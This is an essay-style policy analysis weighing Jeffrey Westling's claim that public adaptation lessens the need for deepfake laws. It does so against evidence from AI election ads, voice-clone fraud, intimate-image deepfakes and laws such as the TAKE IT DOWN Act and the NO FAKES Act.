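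In the Texas Senate race, a group called Citizens for Sanity ran AI-made ads attacking the Democrat, James Talarico. By June 22 the ads had roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to PolitiFact. Impressions count each time an ad appears on a screen, so one person may account for several, and they don't measure whether anyone believed the ad. Talarico replied with an ad in which he walks past television sets playing the Republican attacks and denies their claims. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI" (Shuham, 2026, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*).

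In late October, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) said the ads' electoral impact was "yet to be seen". Talarico won, and Democrats took both houses of Congress, according to *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms* (McFall, 2026). These results alone don't show whether the AI ads worked, because the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm and nobody knows how the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, would have done without the ads.

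FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* refers to growing evidence that such ads may backfire. Such a penalty would be the kind of social norm Westling predicts. So far the norm looks partisan. Shuham found that Democrats were shunning AI ads and attacking Republicans for using them, while Republicans were going "all in".

### Denials, trust and labels

Public awareness of deepfakes could worsen one harm, the liar's dividend, in which people escape blame by calling real evidence fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using real political scandals and invented denials. Politicians who called the story misinformation kept more support when the evidence was a written report, but the same denial did little when the evidence was video. This is the best evidence that people still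 trusted video after they had heard of deepfakes, but the researchers ran the experiments before anyone could cheaply generate convincing footage.

Politicians still try to dismiss real images as fake. In 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a photo of Kamala Harris's crowd was AI-generated. In September 2025, he said that a video of someone dropping a bag from a White House window was probably AI-made, although his staff had already explained that it showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might have to just blame AI.

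Simon and Altay accept that the risk is real but doubt that AI adds much to "plain old lying". They note that investigators can still compare pictures of the same event from different angles with witness accounts, and that no systematic research has shown the excuse reshaping a major political story. Those checks work well for a rally that thousands of people filmed but less well for a single recording made in private, which is where a politician has most to gain from a denial.

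General trust in news has not collapsed. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 40% of people across dozens of countries said they trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. But 58% worried about telling true from false news online. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), experts said that voters might start to doubt what is real. Some experimental evidence supports this. In a small German study that Simon and Altay describe, seeing one short deepfake lowered the credibility people gave to all types of media, even after they learned that it was fake. The study did not follow up with participants, so the effect may have been brief. BuzzFeed's Obama clip, which Westling treats as a model of public education, had a similar effect in a British experiment reported by Good Authority. Viewers who were left uncertain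 by the clip trusted news on social media less.

Provenance labels could give viewers a more reliable way to judge a video than the reputation of whoever shared it. A camera or an AI generator attaches a signed record of how it made the file, and a platform can show that record to users. The system works only if every company that handles the file preserves the record and displays it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users where it came from, in a description they had to open. Viewers therefore can't tell much from a missing label about whether a video is real. Genuine older footage has no label, and neither does a fake whose record a platform has removed. Viewers who learn to look for AI labels may even become easier to fool, because most AI campaign ads are unlabeled and viewers could mistake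 them for real footage.

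## Whether adaptation removes the need for law

Westling weighs the benefits of new rules against their drawbacks and concludes that the need for them is "strongly lessened". If society mostly handles the effect of deepfakes on its own, new rules can achieve less but still have drawbacks. In the abstract of *Are Deep Fakes a Shallow Concern?* he expects such rules to be imperfect and possibly harmful to valuable technology.

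The adaptation argument works only for harms that shrink as people learn about deepfakes. It also doesn't show that society can do without law. Fraud and defamation were already illegal while society adapted to Photoshop, so that example shows at most that no major new laws were needed. Westling seems to accept this, since he asks whether "existing regulatory tools and free market forces" will be enough.

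### Section 230 and education

Westling objects to weakening Section 230 because of how he expects platforms to respond. In their 2019 briefing for the R Street Institute, he and Duan predicted that if platforms faced more liability, some would stop moderating and become a "dumb pipe", while others would remove too much.

A platform might remove too much. Suppose someone reports a video as an illegal fake. The platform earns less than a cent from the video, and its lawyers see a 1% chance of having to pay $10,000 if it stays up. Keeping the video would cost $100 on average, so the platform deletes it, even though it is almost certainly lawful. The "dumb pipe" prediction is less convincing as an answer to Citron and Wittes, because a platform that did nothing would fail their "reasonable steps" test and lose its immunity.

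Westling and Duan relied instead on pressure from users and on the detection software that companies and universities were building. But a company can reverse voluntary measures at any time. In August 2026, 18 lawmakers objected that Meta had rolled back its election safeguards before the midterms, according to Congressman Kevin Mullin's *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026).

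Westling wanted Congress to educate the public so that people would adjust sooner and suffer less harm. If fakes at first deceived people at a rate of 100,000 a year, and that rate fell steadily to zero over ten years, they would deceive 500,000 people in all. Education that cut the ten years to five would halve the total to 250,000. That gain depends on awareness bringing the rate down, and it does nothing for the remaining 250,000. In his 2020 letter to a House subcommittee, Westling left Congress a possible role in limiting the harm he expected in the meantime, provided that any response addressed "the actual harms" of deepfakes and did not impose "overbearing regulations on the market".

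### Harm that does not depend on belief

Non-consensual intimate imagery is the clearest case in which awareness doesn't remove the harm. In his first Techdirt essay, Westling called such videos "outright appalling" and said they had rightly caused outrage as an invasion of privacy. But he treated the outrage mainly as public education, which might reduce the technology's harms by making people more aware of it. If classmates pass around a fake nude picture of a student, their knowing it is fake does little to help her. O'Donnell (2021) points out in *Have We No Decency?* that pornographic deepfakes do harm however few people watch them, while election fakes have to spread widely to matter.

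The available figures measure exposure or output better than they measure the number of victims. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-Hour Deadline* (2025) cites an estimate by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, that about 2.3 million American high school students were exposed to deepfake intimate images in the 2023–24 school year. The estimate, scaled up from a survey, counts students exposed to the images rather than those depicted in them, so one picture that goes around a school can add hundreds.

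A larger episode began at the end of 2025, when people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to digitally undress people in photographs. The New York Times estimated that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days. This is the number of images, not of women, and some of the women may have consented.

Musk helped promote the trend, as Mike Masnick recounted on Techdirt. Musk asked Grok to put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini and called the result "perfect". After the press reported that people were doing this to children, he said that anyone who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences". Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, and other people have sued the company.

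The outcry had an effect, as Westling's theory predicts, but much of that effect came through criminal law and the courts. Reddit had banned its deepfake forum almost eight years earlier, which gave people plenty of time to learn what the technology could do. Masnick, who generally distrusts broad internet regulation, wrote that social disapproval of these tools was "still catching up to the technology".

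### Fraud needs only one believer

Fraud does depend on deception, so awareness can help more. A company can make its staff call back on a known number before they send money, and a family can agree on a password. These proxy signals work however good the forged voice is. But even if the public is skeptical on average, a criminal can still catch one person off guard.

In February 2025, callers used a cloned voice of Italy's defense minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask wealthy business people for money, supposedly to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million, which police later traced to a Dutch account and froze. The callers also relied on the minister's authority and an invented emergency that explained the hurry and the secrecy. Trust in the source, which is supposed to help people judge recordings, made this fraud possible.

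The cost of such fraud is hard to measure. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. That total excludes unreported losses and doesn't separate scams that used deepfakes, such as cloned voices, from those that used ordinary phone calls and emails.

Automation can also offset the benefit of public education. A criminal who calls 10,000 people and deceives 1% of them has 100 victims. If education cuts the rate to 0.1%, the number falls to 10, but software that makes ten times as many calls brings it back to 100.

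Social media posts also have most of their effect within hours, according to a response in Lawfare to claims that concern about deep fakes was overblown. Much of the damage from fraud and sexual fakes therefore comes before anyone can debunk or remove them.

Still, fraud is a weaker argument for new deepfake laws than sexual imagery is, because fraud is already illegal whatever tools the criminal uses. Investigators mainly need to find the people responsible and recover the money quickly. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on whether to update its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, or take other action against advertising practices that may help such scams spread. New duties for platforms would again raise Westling's concern that platforms will remove too much content.

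### Laws against conduct, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

A defender of Westling can accept all this and reply that these harms justify narrow laws against what people do with deepfakes, not rules on deepfakes as such. Westling and Duan took this position in their 2019 briefing. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue more generally that the use of AI should not make lawful conduct illegal or illegal conduct acceptable. They add that, in practice, people can avoid a law that defines AI narrowly by switching to another tool, while a law that defines it broadly may cover ordinary photo editing.

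This is a good reply, but it no longer supports the general inference that adaptation removes the need for law. Lawmakers would have to check whether existing law covers each harm, and the adaptation claim would help them only with harms that depend on people believing the forgery.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is the main federal example. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it on April 28, 2025. TIME (2025) reported that its supporters ranged from the conservative American Principles Project to the progressive group Public Citizen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, the criminal provisions took effect when the bill became law in May 2025, but platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set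 up a removal process.

Enforcement of the platform rules is at an early stage. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, and by September it was asking victims to report any platform that missed the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). That month, James Strahler received the first sentence under the Act, 15 years in prison. His crimes involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims (Cole, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026), so his sentence doesn't show what a court would impose for a fake image alone.

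The Act's criminal part fits Westling's "actual harms" test well, because it punishes a person for a specific injury and treats real and AI-made pictures alike. This is an inference, since Westling has not published a view of the Act.

Westling would probably worry more about the removal rule. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) explains that Congress left Section 230 in place and made a platform's failure to comply an unfair or deceptive practice under the FTC's statute. That avoids the amendment he opposed, but fear of the FTC gives platforms much the same reason to delete too much as fear of lawsuits would. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images are "a serious and gendered harm" but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". President Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself",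 which gave critics a specific reason for concern.

Minnesota went further and banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. In another Techdirt article, Masnick condemned the apps but thought xAI had a good case, because he considered the law badly drafted and far too broad. Westling would probably oppose the law too, since he and Duan advised against targeting the technology.

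### Election deepfakes in court

Powers Gardner and Cleland report that thirty-one states had passed laws on election deepfakes by the 2026 midterms. In August, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described these laws as a patchwork that left voters with uneven protection.

California's law covered "materially deceptive" digital content from 120 days before an election until 60 days after it, and let almost anyone who received the content sue. A federal court suspended the law in 2024 and struck it down in 2025. The court found that the law also covered parody and satire, and that the state could have relied on counterspeech, which means answering false speech with more speech. A court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026.

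The ruling on counterspeech gives the adaptation claim some legal weight. If voters can learn to reject a political fake once someone exposes it, a ban is harder to justify as the least restrictive remedy. The argument is weak for sexual images, because a correction doesn't undo the injury.

Texas's much narrower 2019 law, which covers only deceptive fake videos in the 30 days before an election, is still in force. Powers Gardner and Cleland note that nobody has challenged it as seriously as California's law, so its survival doesn't prove it is constitutional. A Texas appeals court has struck down a broader provision of the same statute. Westling would probably prefer the Texas law to California's, though he might ask why it covers videos made by one method but not lies told by other means.

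Relying on older laws is also risky because they may not cover the conduct in question. In 2024, a political consultant arranged robocalls that used a cloned voice of Joe Biden to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home. The state charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the laws did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot. A jury acquitted him of every state charge in June 2025, though the Federal Communications Commission had already fined him $6 million under its rules on disguising a caller's number.

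Powers Gardner and Cleland want narrow rules, aimed mainly at campaigns and paid consultants, on matters such as false voting dates, impersonation and invented endorsements. Such rules might miss the kind of fake they say election officials now worry about most. The Los Angeles County registrar said that during California's June 2026 primary, someone used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting to support claims of fraud. If the maker of a fake is anonymous and works for no campaign, voters still depend on officials and reporters to expose it quickly.

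### Labels on political ads

Disclosure rules restrict speech less than bans do, and Westling has been more open to them. By September 2024 he was director of technology and innovation policy at the American Action Forum, another think tank. The FCC had proposed that television stations ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated material, and tell viewers if they did. In *Comments on Disclosure and Transparency of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content in Political Advertisements*, Westling (2024) accepted that such disclosures "could provide benefits to Americans".

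Westling still cited his 2019 paper, and his view of the risk had hardly changed. He noted that Trump had shared an AI-made image suggesting that Taylor Swift supported him, and that the press coverage then focused on Trump's use of a fake. He thought pictures of actors posing as her fans would have received much less coverage. The example shows that a fake can embarrass the person who uses it, but Swift is one of the most famous people in the world, and her fans could check the claim immediately.

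His main objection was that the FCC had no power over online ads. Viewers who got used to seeing AI labels on television might assume that an unlabeled video on YouTube was real. He therefore wanted the FCC to act only together with the Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance. He also warned that stations would have to collect and store advertisers' answers while their online competitors would not, which could push campaigns to spend more online.

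Westling offered no experiment showing that viewers would draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label, but the worry is plausible. It also complicates his theory, because a label is a proxy signal, and he was describing how a signal that appears on only some media could mislead people who had learned to rely on it. His solution was for regulators to coordinate, so in this case he thought good rules might help people adapt.

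### The NO FAKES Act

Later that year Westling returned to platform liability in *The Pros and Cons of the NO FAKES Act*, written with Barbara Batycka for the American Action Forum. It appears to be his most recent published work on deepfakes. The Senate bill it discusses would give everyone a federal property right in their own voice and likeness. People could sue those who made or shared an unauthorized digital replica, and they could also sue platforms, because Section 230 doesn't protect against intellectual property claims. A platform would avoid liability if it removed a replica as soon as technically and practically feasible after a complaint.

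Westling and Batycka expected platforms to remove lawful parodies to avoid legal trouble, and found exceptions such as "bona fide news" too vague. But they acknowledged that the bill would give individuals strong protection, and they asked Congress to clarify it rather than reject it.

Senators and House members introduced a revised NO FAKES Act in May 2026. Sen. Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* lists backers as varied as Getty Images, the American Medical Association and RAINN, a network that supports victims of sexual violence. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record companies, called it a "consensus bill". It had not become law by July, when the Cato Institute (2026) attacked it for bypassing Section 230 and inviting "massive collateral censorship".

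The bill exempts satire, parody, commentary and news, according to Haynes Boone's *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*. These exceptions would help someone who reached a court, but a platform has little reason to fight over a single clip. FIRE, a free-speech group, made this objection to an earlier version, arguing that one complaint could get lawful speech removed. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, adds that the bill would keep state laws on digital replicas that existed at the start of 2025, so companies would have to follow both federal and state rules.

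The bill is probably too broad by Westling's test, because it is based on a person's ownership of their likeness rather than on an injury such as fraud or sexual humiliation, and heirs could enforce the right after the person's death. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says in its *NO FAKES One Pager* that existing law already covers most harms of this kind and that Congress should fill the gaps with "narrowly targeted fixes". The R Street Institute, Westling's former employer, and the American Civil Liberties Union signed a joint letter against the bill, according to EFF's *The No Fakes Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, and News*.
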